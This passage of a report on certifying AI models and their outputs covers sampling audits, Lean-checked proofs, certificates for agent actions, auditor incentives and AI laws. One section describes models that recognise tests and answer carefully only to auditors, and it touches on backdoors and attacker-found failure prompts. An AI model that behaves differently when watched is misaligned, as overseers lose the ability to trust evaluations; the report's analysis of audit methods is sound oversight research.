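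A rejection is also hard to interpret. An honest certificate is guaranteed to pass only if the user's population is the same as the producer's, so a hospital with unusual patients might reject a model that would have served it well. For now, the hospital would do better to test the finished network on its own scans. About 740 labelled scans are enough to estimate the network's accuracy to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

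### What sampling cannot cover

A random sample measures average behaviour, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. A chatbot that fails in one out of every hundred million ordinary conversations has a 97% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. Someone who finds the wording that causes the failure can use it every time. The backdoors described earlier are an extreme case of this. An auditor can certify that nearly all random changes to a scan leave the verdict the same, which is one of the claims Couteau and colleagues cover. That doesn't rule out a rare change that alters the verdict, which an attacker would search for.

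A score can go out of date even without an attacker. Suppose a network has a certified error rate of 5%, and the hospital then buys a new type of scanner that produces 10% of its images. If the network gets all of those wrong, its error rate rises to 14.5%, though the certificate remains valid for the old population. The hospital can limit this risk by testing again whenever its equipment or patients change, but only if it notices the change.

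Models that can detect tests are harder to deal with, because a commitment fixes the weights, but the same weights can produce careful answers to prompts that look like a test and careless ones to everything else. Regulators exposed a similar problem in 2015 in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for such a model. If the test prompts were a random sample of ordinary use, the model could not tell them apart from other prompts. But auditors usually write their own prompts, and three million invented conversations about dangerous topics may look unlike real ones. In that case, the score measures how the model behaves towards auditors. Sampling from real use would fix this if users agreed to share their conversations, but any failure the auditor counted would already have reached a user.

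## Certifying what a model produces instead of the model

A model that recognises tests can pass an audit and still behave badly afterwards, but recognising tests doesn't help it if someone checks every answer before using it. Nobody has to prove anything about the model, because each output or action comes with its own certificate and the consumer discards any output whose certificate fails.

A claim about a model covers every input in a range, while a claim about an output, Q(x, y), covers one known input x and one known answer y. Because the weights don't appear in Q, the consumer doesn't need to see them, and the developer can replace the model without invalidating any certificates. The specification also has to describe only one task, such as sorting a list, rather than everything users might ask.

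Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, proves the basic guarantee for AI that writes programs. If a program can go into use only after a sound checker has accepted it, every program in use meets its specification, however unreliable the model that wrote it. The checker may reject correct programs, in which case the model tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, no matter how the earlier ones failed, then n attempts all fail with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.27, that is about 4% after ten attempts. This p must hold for the particular task being attempted, so the average success rate across tasks can't be used in its place. A model that always solves 27% of tasks and never solves the others still solves only 27% after ten attempts.

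*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes training models to usually give a correct answer and convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier's soundness holds for every input, including those on which the model does badly. The model's average quality therefore determines how often the consumer gets an answer, but not whether an accepted answer is right.

Certifying outputs has drawbacks. It can't cover a condolence letter or a business plan, because these have no formal standard to meet. A policy may also permit each of many outputs that together do harm. The model itself gets no safer, so nothing restrains it if someone connects it to a system without a checker. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* calls a similar proposal "boxing", which means controlling what passes between an AI and the world, as opposed to aligning the AI.

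### Mathematical proofs

Certifying the output already works in mathematics, because Lean can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry Reservoir, divides the work between consumer and producer much as proof-carrying code did in 1996. The consumer writes a challenge file that states the theorem, and the producer supplies a solution file with the proof. A third file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proof may use. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 results on the Riemann zeta function passed this check.

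Checking can be very quick if the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. skybrian-links reposts the account of a mathematician who received a 12-page AI-written argument for a counterexample in algebra, declined to read it and asked for a Lean version. A 1,076-line version arrived four hours later. Compiling it on a laptop and confirming that it stated the right claim took less than five minutes.

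The Yang–Mills proof was much harder to judge. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, withheld the material while reviewing it. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). The committee released the Lean proof on 10 November with a part still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). The remaining material followed on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

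Lean established that the formal theorem was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. The theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it didn't establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory rather than some other one. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers don't check.

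### Statements that are false and statements that are weak

Some mistakes in a statement are noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile.

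A similar argument supports a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of it, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, twice the length of Appel and colleagues' entire trusted base. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions. It considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is correct, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

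A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one, so trying to prove it won't reveal the mistake. A safety specification that omits a danger is weak in this way, and a developer with a model to sell has little reason to strengthen it.

Readers can also overestimate what a Lean file covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Lean code accompanies 290 of the results, but for about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

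DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, which takes scarce human attention. They now object to automated proofs on grounds of specification, regress and utility. The utility objection matters a lot for mathematics, where the goal is understanding, but less to a bank that runs a certified program, because the bank needs to know what the proof establishes, not how.

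The other two objections apply to the bank as well. Somebody has to read the specification, and trusting a proof means trusting its checker. Xena notes that Lean itself had a soundness bug, and a post-mortem on it appeared in August 2026. Even so, a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had Lean code.

### Programs that come with proofs

AI can also write software together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) calls this vericoding and reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The differences probably come largely from the tools, since Dafny finds many proof steps by itself and Lean usually needs more of them written out. The success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures date from November 2025, and AI has since proved far harder theorems,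 so current models probably do better.

Such rates measure how often a model satisfies a specification, even if the specification is wrong. Even a specification for sorting a list can be wrong. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list satisfies it. If it also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, a program can satisfy it and still overwrite the original list. Priami compares sorting programs and finds that an observer who sees only the returned value cannot distinguish a program that overwrites its input from one that doesn't.

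*Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes VeriBench, a benchmark that gives the model a Python program or its description and requires it to write the theorems too. This tests the model's specifications, but someone has to judge whether the theorems cover enough of the program's behavior.

### What cheaper proofs do for claims about weights

Finding proofs was the main difficulty for producers of proof-carrying code, and AI is quickly making it cheaper. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a Lean certificate. The stated computing cost for all ten was about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that translating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verifying it took a further 17 hours.

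A proof that takes little compute to find can still take a lot to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena reports that a first attempt to compile it ran out of memory. A later attempt succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent for the purpose.

For claims about a network's own weights, better search helps most when a short proof exists but nobody has found it. An AI might discover a tighter way to bound attention and prove once that the method is sound, which would shorten the proofs for many transformers. But some true claims about ReLU networks probably have no short proof to find.

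It also cannot prove a false claim, such as that a fragile network is robust, or a claim that nobody has stated formally. Tegmark proposes avoiding proofs about weights by deploying verified code instead of the network, but this works only for knowledge that can be turned into a program. He conjectures that the share of such knowledge grows as networks become more intelligent.

### Turning a policy into arithmetic

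Several proposals from 2026 extend the idea from proofs and programs to the actions of AI agents. Murdoch Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* translates a policy from logic into polynomials, which can then be checked using a short cryptographic proof. True statements get the value 0 and false ones a positive value.

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² |
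| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |
| A holds for every line of a table | the sum of A over all lines |

No value is negative, so a sum is 0 only if every term is 0. A product is 0 only if at least one factor is 0.

One of Gabbay's examples is a certificate that 2² = 4. The producer fills in a table in which each line points to the line it builds on:

| Line | Base | Exponent | Result | Builds on line |
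|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (not used) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The specification gives each line two options. Either its exponent is 0 and its result is 1, or it has the same base as the line it points to, an exponent one higher, and a result equal to the base times the earlier result. For line 3, the first option has the value (2 − 0)² + (4 − 1)² = 13, and the second has the value (2 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² + (4 − 2 × 2)² = 0. Their product is 0, so the line is valid. If the producer writes 5 instead of 4, the values become 20 and 1, and their product is 20, so the line is invalid.

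A separate check confirms that every pointer leads to a line in the table. A producer who supplies only line 3 fails this check because the evidence for that line is missing, even though 2² is 4.

The agent would send its action with a short proof that it has a table whose total is 0, rather than the table itself. The proof could also hide the data in the table. But many proof systems calculate modulo a prime, where nonzero squares can add up to 0. Modulo 5, for example, 1² + 2² = 0, so two false equations joined by "and" would count as true. The translation therefore needs either a different encoding or a proof system built for whole numbers, such as Zinc, which Gabbay suggests.

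### Certificates around a language model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) certifies the steps around the language model, not the model itself. In a question-answering system, a language model splits the answer into separate claims, and another AI component scores how strongly each retrieved document supports or contradicts each claim. Rules written in Lean then classify each claim as supported, contradicted, contested or unknown, and block the answer if too much of it is contradicted or contested.

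On HotpotQA, a public question set, the method caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity wrongly blocked at least 26.6% of sound answers when set to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds, so this result is weaker evidence than a first-attempt success would be.

Another type of certificate states what must hold before and after each of an agent's actions. In a test file system, this approach blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with a target of 95% and with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The approach didn't block any legitimate deletions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them, not because of an error in Lean. This is a rare measurement of how often a specification misses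 unsafe actions.

The certificates also rely on five kinds of judgement that can't be proved mathematically, such as whether two phrasings mean the same thing and whether a document supports a claim. Lean lists them as named assumptions, so an auditor can at least ask for evidence for each.

Avni and colleagues designed proof-carrying output for decisions made under published rules. An authority publishes a rule that a program can evaluate from signed documents and the AI's output. The user has an independent validator check the proof that comes with the output. Before acting, the user also records a commitment to the question, rule, output, proof, validator version and time in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The proof stays private until an audit, and the user can't then replace it or deny which rule applied.

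| Proposal | What works | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gabbay | the translation into polynomials, with a proof that it preserves truth | a full cryptographic implementation, in progress in 2026, and measurements of its cost |
| Koomullil | 22 types of certificate in Lean, and four pilot tests | a single report card for each answer, and the Lean proof that the guarantees combine over more than two steps |
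| Avni and colleagues | examples for tax, self-driving vehicles and recommendations | small language models, published by regulators, that would write the proofs |

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers under this policy:

> the supplier is on the approved list, and the amount matches the purchase order, and the warehouse has confirmed delivery, and nobody has paid this invoice before, and (the amount is at most €10,000 or a manager has signed)

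Every clause compares records, so the policy fits Gabbay's scheme well. But if the company holds all the records, an ordinary program can evaluate the policy without any proof. A certificate is worth producing only when the checker can't see the records or didn't observe the payment. For example, a bank might want to know that a payment follows the policy without reading the purchase orders, or an auditor might ask about it three years later.

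The certificate would still be valid if someone had forged the delivery note. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave the authenticity of inputs to other methods. A supplier could also split €180,000 into 20 invoices of €9,000, each of which the policy permits without a manager's signature. A monthly limit would prevent this, but the certificate would then have to cover a running total as well as each payment. The company would also have to update that total before checking the next payment. Otherwise, two payments could each receive a valid certificate based on the same remaining budget.

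### Giving medical advice

Koomullil gives the example of a system that recommends a drug for a patient with a creatinine clearance of 22 millilitres per minute, which indicates poor kidney function. The system reports 95% support for its recommendation. It claims that 22 is within the drug's permitted range, but the official label, which the system retrieved, contradicts this. A score that counts only support misses the contradiction, but a rule that looks for contradictions blocks the recommendation. If the label gave a minimum of 30, a certificate could prove that a patient's recorded value meets it. No such proof would exist for this patient, because 22 is below the minimum.

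The rest of the advice is harder to certify. The kidney measurement may be out of date, or another drug may suit the patient better. The certificate also covers only the claims in the answer. If the answer omits a dangerous interaction with the patient's other medicines, there may be no false claim to block. A hospital could require every recommendation to be checked against a fixed list of interactions, but that helps only if the record lists everything the patient takes.

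Koomullil does not try to certify that a diagnosis is correct, and Avni and colleagues exclude free prose. A hospital could reasonably demand certificates for dose limits and listed interactions, but would still need a doctor to judge the advice as a whole.

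## Incentives of developers, buyers and auditors

Certificates are designed to take little work to check, so most of the work falls on the developer that produces them. Most of the benefit goes to buyers, auditors and people who never see the certificate. A developer will produce certificates only if certified models earn it more money, or if someone it depends on insists on them.

### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

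Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Good and bad used cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer less.

In Akerlof's example, put into dollars, owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

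Balan and colleagues point out that customers of companies that host AI models may find it hard to judge a model's quality by hand. A dishonest host could therefore undercut an honest one. Suppose an honest host spends $1 to produce a million tokens with a large model, while a rival secretly runs a smaller model for 40 cents. The rival can charge 80 cents and make a profit, but the honest host would lose money at that price. Customers who suspect this may refuse to pay for the larger model.

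### Why silence should count against the seller

A seller who can prove quality has an incentive to disclose it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can be vague. If a box is labeled "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number, even with no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman whose customer can detect that information is missing.

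For example, three developers might sell X-ray networks that are worth €100,000, €50,000 and €30,000 a year to a hospital. The hospitals know these three values but not which network has which value, and they pay what they expect a network to be worth. The table shows each developer's yearly income per customer, in thousands of euros, after paying for any certificate.

| Developer | Value to a hospital | No certificates exist | Certificates are free | A certificate costs 30 | A certificate costs 70 |
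|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Without certificates, every developer gets the average price of 60. If certificates are free, A proves its quality and charges 100. An uncertified network must then come from B or C and is worth 40 on average, so B gets a certificate too. Only C is then left without a certificate, so buyers can tell its quality as well as if it had one.

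If certification costs 30, A still gains from certifying, but B would keep only 20 of its 50 and does better by staying silent. If it costs 70, nobody certifies and the hospitals learn nothing.

When the certificate costs 30, the three developers together earn 150 instead of 180, because A spends the other 30 on its proof. If B needs 45 a year to stay in business, it closes, even though its network is worth 50 to a hospital. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim describe a more general form of this effect, in which costly certification can lower overall welfare, partly by pushing out good producers who have no certificate.

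The example treats quality as fixed, so it leaves out the main benefit of certificates, which is that they give developers more reason to improve quality. Suppose C could raise its network's value from 30 to 60. Without certificates, this would raise the price by 10 for all three developers, so C would get only a third of the benefit. With free certificates, C would get all 30.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

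The argument assumes that proving a claim is cheap and that buyers understand the claim, care about it, and notice when a certificate is missing.

Developers can afford to prove which model gave an answer if customers check only a sample of replies, but they often can't prove how a large model behaves over a whole range of inputs, however much they spend. When a developer publishes no such proof, buyers therefore can't easily tell why. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that if some sellers have no information to disclose, sellers with bad news can hide among them. Developers with weak networks can likewise hide among those who have robust networks but can't find a proof. Suppose 50 out of 100 developers have robust networks, but only 10 of those 50 manage to prove it. Of the 90 developers without a proof, 40 have robust networks, or 44%, so a buyer learns very little from the lack of one. If 45 had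 found proofs, only 5 of the remaining 55 developers would have robust networks, or 9%, and a buyer would be right to avoid them.

Claims also have to be easy to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose ulcer research a patient would need years of medical training to understand. The doctor could simply say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can check that. AI developers have a similar problem. A hospital manager can understand "safe for clinical use", but no one can prove it. A developer might be able to prove that no change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in any pixel alters the model's verdict, but the manager won't know how much that is worth. Certificates are also difficult to compare. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs.

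Milgrom considered buyers who can absorb only a few facts. If a developer has twenty results and the buyer has time for three, the developer presents its best three. A sensible buyer then assumes that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three. But the buyer can make this inference only if it knows that the other seventeen exist.

Buyers may also care about different things. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers' tastes vary, a firm may withhold information about its quality even if disclosure is free. For some dangerous abilities, the market may not reward developers at all for proving that a model lacks them. Proof that a chatbot can't help someone build a weapon mostly benefits people other than the buyer, who might even prefer a model that refuses less.

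The assumption that buyers notice silence has been tested in the laboratory, with discouraging results.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of this silence unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys one AI model for reading X-rays every ten years gets hardly any feedback. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence from healthcare, education and finance, and concludes that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in practice. As long as almost no AI developer offers certificates, a buyer can't infer anything about a particular developer from the lack of one.

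Proofs of identity for hosted models come closest to meeting all four conditions. The claim is easy to understand, customers care about getting what they paid for, and spot checks keep the cost down.

### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Many buyers will rely on an auditor instead of judging certificates themselves, and the company under audit usually pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has audited its more polluting factories this way since 1996. Private auditors measure a plant's pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and often paid them less than the measurements would have cost.

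Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
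- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

The clearest evidence of cheating was the number of readings just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

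| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut this by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

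Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest. John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors, but since the 1970s the companies that issue bonds have paid for most ratings. According to the US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

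### What a mechanical checker changes

A checker gives the same verdict whoever pays for it, so a developer can't shop around for a lenient one. But a checker wouldn't have stopped the Gujarat auditors, who made up readings. A proof that those readings were below the limit would have been valid even though the readings were false.

In an AI audit, someone still has to choose the test data, the labels and the specification. A proof removes the auditor's discretion over whether a claim holds, but not over which claim is tested, and that choice can greatly benefit the developer. Suppose an auditor accepts any of ten benchmarks, and a mediocre model has an independent 20% chance of passing each. The chance that it passes at least one is 89%. An auditor who lets the developer pick the benchmark can therefore make a pass much more likely without saying anything false.

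A public body could apply the Gujarat reforms to these choices by assigning an auditor at random to draw the test data, paying auditors from a common fund, and having a second auditor repeat some of the tests on fresh data. Repeat tests should work better for AI than for pollution, because a plant's emissions can change in the ten days or so between two visits, while a commitment ensures that both auditors test the same model.

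### How certificates could backfire

Developers who choose their own claims will tend to certify what is easy to prove. An X-ray developer might offer certificates for changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, which look thorough but wouldn't reveal that the network always misses a rare disease. In the 1996 scheme, the consumer prevented this by writing the specification. A single hospital has too little bargaining power to do that, but a national health service could. But a buyer who demands a proof that nobody can produce will get no offers and may have to settle for a weaker proof.

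A certificate can also do harm if people think it guarantees more than it does. Hospital staff who know that a network is "certified" may check its results less carefully. Since people tend to overlook missing information, a standard form could list every property that matters and show which ones have no certificate. Food labels work in a similar way, since manufacturers have to list the sugar content.

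Large developers may gain from requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. A €1 million certificate costs €1,000 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers, and €100,000 per customer for one with ten. Akerlof warned that the institutions that solve the lemons problem can concentrate power. But a company with no reputation has the most to gain from proof. Dranove and Jin mention the common view that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the US in the 1970s. Free proving software would help small developers, but they would still be at a disadvantage if their largest competitors wrote the list of required properties.

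Training a model for provable robustness lowers its accuracy, which is the most direct drawback of certification. One network in the 2026 verification competition made about 1,000 extra mistakes per 10,000 small photographs in exchange for protection against tiny changes to the images. A company that screens uploads from strangers might accept that loss, but a hospital whose images come straight from its own scanners probably shouldn't. A buyer can require a minimum accuracy as well as robustness, and may do better to give up the certificate if no network meets both requirements.

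### Warranties, insurers and large buyers

A developer could offer a warranty instead of a proof. Grossman argues that this works when quality is hard to verify but failures are easy to see, because a seller who refuses to cover failures reveals doubts about the product. A warranty also needs no formal specification, so a developer could agree to pay for every missed cancer without anyone defining cancer in terms of pixels. However, Dranove and Jin note that warranties are uncommon for professional services, whose quality customers struggle to judge even afterwards, and almost unheard of for hospital care. A missed cancer may be discovered only years later, and the doctor who accepted the network's result may share the blame.

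Insurers have a more direct interest in good evidence, because they pay when things go wrong. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Insurers are starting to do something similar for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors. A payout can depend on whether a system has got worse, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. A commitment to the model and a certified score from the start of the policy would help settle such a claim. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a published standard and audits. Standard policy wordings introduced in the US in January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, which gives businesses a reason to look for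 separate insurance.

A certificate's value to an insurer depends on how much it reduces expected losses. If a policy pays €10 million and the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, the expected loss is €100,000 a year. A certificate that halved the risk would justify a discount of up to €50,000 a year. But insurers have no long record of claims from certified and uncertified models, so they can't yet tell whether a certificate would halve the risk or leave it unchanged.

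Lawsuits also create demand for evidence, though often about behaviour that nobody can certify. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed in a case about the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot. No existing proof method could have established that months of conversation would be safe for a vulnerable teenager. Liability can also discourage developers from issuing some certificates, because a signed record of which model gave which reply gives an injured user better evidence, even though it protects the developer against false accusations.

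*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes demand for AI audits that comes from legislation from demand that comes from companies' own governance. Large public buyers can add to both by making evidence a condition of sale. In December 2025 the US government's budget office told federal agencies to require language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It asked for evidence including usage policies and documents describing the models, but not for proofs, which is understandable because nobody has a formal definition of ideological neutrality. Agencies could, however, ask for proof that the model they use is the one they evaluated.

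### Why proof-carrying code found few users

By 1996 proof-carrying code had small certificates, a fast checker and a measurable speed advantage, yet mainstream operating systems and browsers didn't adopt it. They relied mostly on signatures, type-safe languages, and sandboxes that restrict what a program can do while it runs. A signature takes almost no work to produce and can be used for any program, and a sandbox requires no work by the producer. Users also wanted more than memory safety, because a memory-safe program can still steal a password if the policy allows it to read one.

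Software producers also had little reason to attach proofs until many computers could check them, and consumers had little reason to install a checker until many programs came with proofs. AI developers and their customers are now in much the same position.

A simpler, related idea did spread. Since 2006 Java compilers have attached a table of types to compiled programs, so that the recipient's computer can check a program in a single pass instead of working out the types itself. Oracle made the table compulsory for new versions of the format in 2011. Programmers hardly noticed, because the compiler produces it automatically. Proofs also became common among SAT solvers after the main competition's organisers began to require them for "no solution" answers.

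In both cases, whoever set the rules could insist on certificates, and software produced them with little extra work by people. Cloud platforms and large buyers could similarly require certificates for AI. They would probably have most success requiring proofs of which model ran, since the serving software could generate these automatically. Requiring proofs of good behaviour would achieve much less for now, because most developers could not comply.

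## Where certificates could enter audits required by law

Governments could also make certificates compulsory, but their laws on frontier AI mostly require documents from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law requires an outside audit. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, but the state would have to find out that a statement was false before it could enforce this rule.

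Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), written before the signing, reports that the bill covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must keep the full audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years, publish redacted versions and send copies to state agencies.

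The framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But the developer writes the framework, so the auditor will largely compare the company's conduct with its own promises. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the consumer wrote the policy, which kept the producer from promising too little.

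The EU's AI Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, which include the hospital's X-ray network. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself. A medical device like the X-ray network has to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the task. The notified body examines the technical documentation, can demand the training and test data, and runs its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can see the weights only if all other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

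These duties were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the member states and the European Parliament backed the later dates in the table.

| Rule | Start | Who checks from outside | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | no required auditor | documents that the developer publishes or files |
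| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | no required auditor | documents that the developer publishes or files |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | independent auditor, every year | the developer's process, compared with its documents |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | usually nobody, since the provider assesses itself | documents and process |
| EU, high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2028 | notified body | documents, process and, if needed, behaviour |
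| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | the Commission, when it chooses to | documents and, if needed, behaviour |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Illinois audits part of a shift from disclosure to verification. Certificates could support that shift without any new law. The AI Act's Annex IV, for example, requires test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An attestation could add evidence that the test ran on the model in question and gave the stated result.

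### Which audit questions a certificate can answer

The table lists questions an auditor might ask under these laws. "Today" means working tools exist, though some have run only on models much smaller than the ones these laws cover.

| Question | Can a certificate answer it? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do customers get the model that the evaluators tested? | today | whether the software around the model changes its behaviour |
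| Did this evaluation, on this model, give this score? | today | whether the test measures the risk |
| Did the developer fix the model before it saw the test? | today, with a commitment in a public log | whether somebody leaked the questions |
| Has the model changed since its last safety report? | today | whether the change matters |
| Does the network withstand every small change to an image? | today for small networks, perhaps later for large ones | whether those changes are the dangerous ones |
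| Did this training run stay below a legal limit on computing power? | perhaps later | whether there were other runs |
| Will the chatbot refuse to help build a weapon? | no, because nobody can state the claim formally | nearly everything |
| Did the developer report every serious incident? | no, it can prove only when it sent a report | whether it kept any incidents back |
| Is the safety framework adequate? | no | everything |
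| Do staff feel free to raise concerns? | no | everything |

The first four questions matter because an evaluation of the wrong model is worthless, and auditors currently have little more than the developer's word that they tested the right one. On the fourth question, the law and the cryptography don't quite match. A commitment changes whenever a single weight does, but the Illinois law requires a new report only when a model is new or "substantially modified". Comparing two hashes can't determine whether an update is substantial, so someone has to decide.

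The questions at the bottom of the table are closer to why these laws exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, researchers would have to agree on what a developer should be claiming before better proof systems could move these questions up the table.

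### What METR saw and the public didn't

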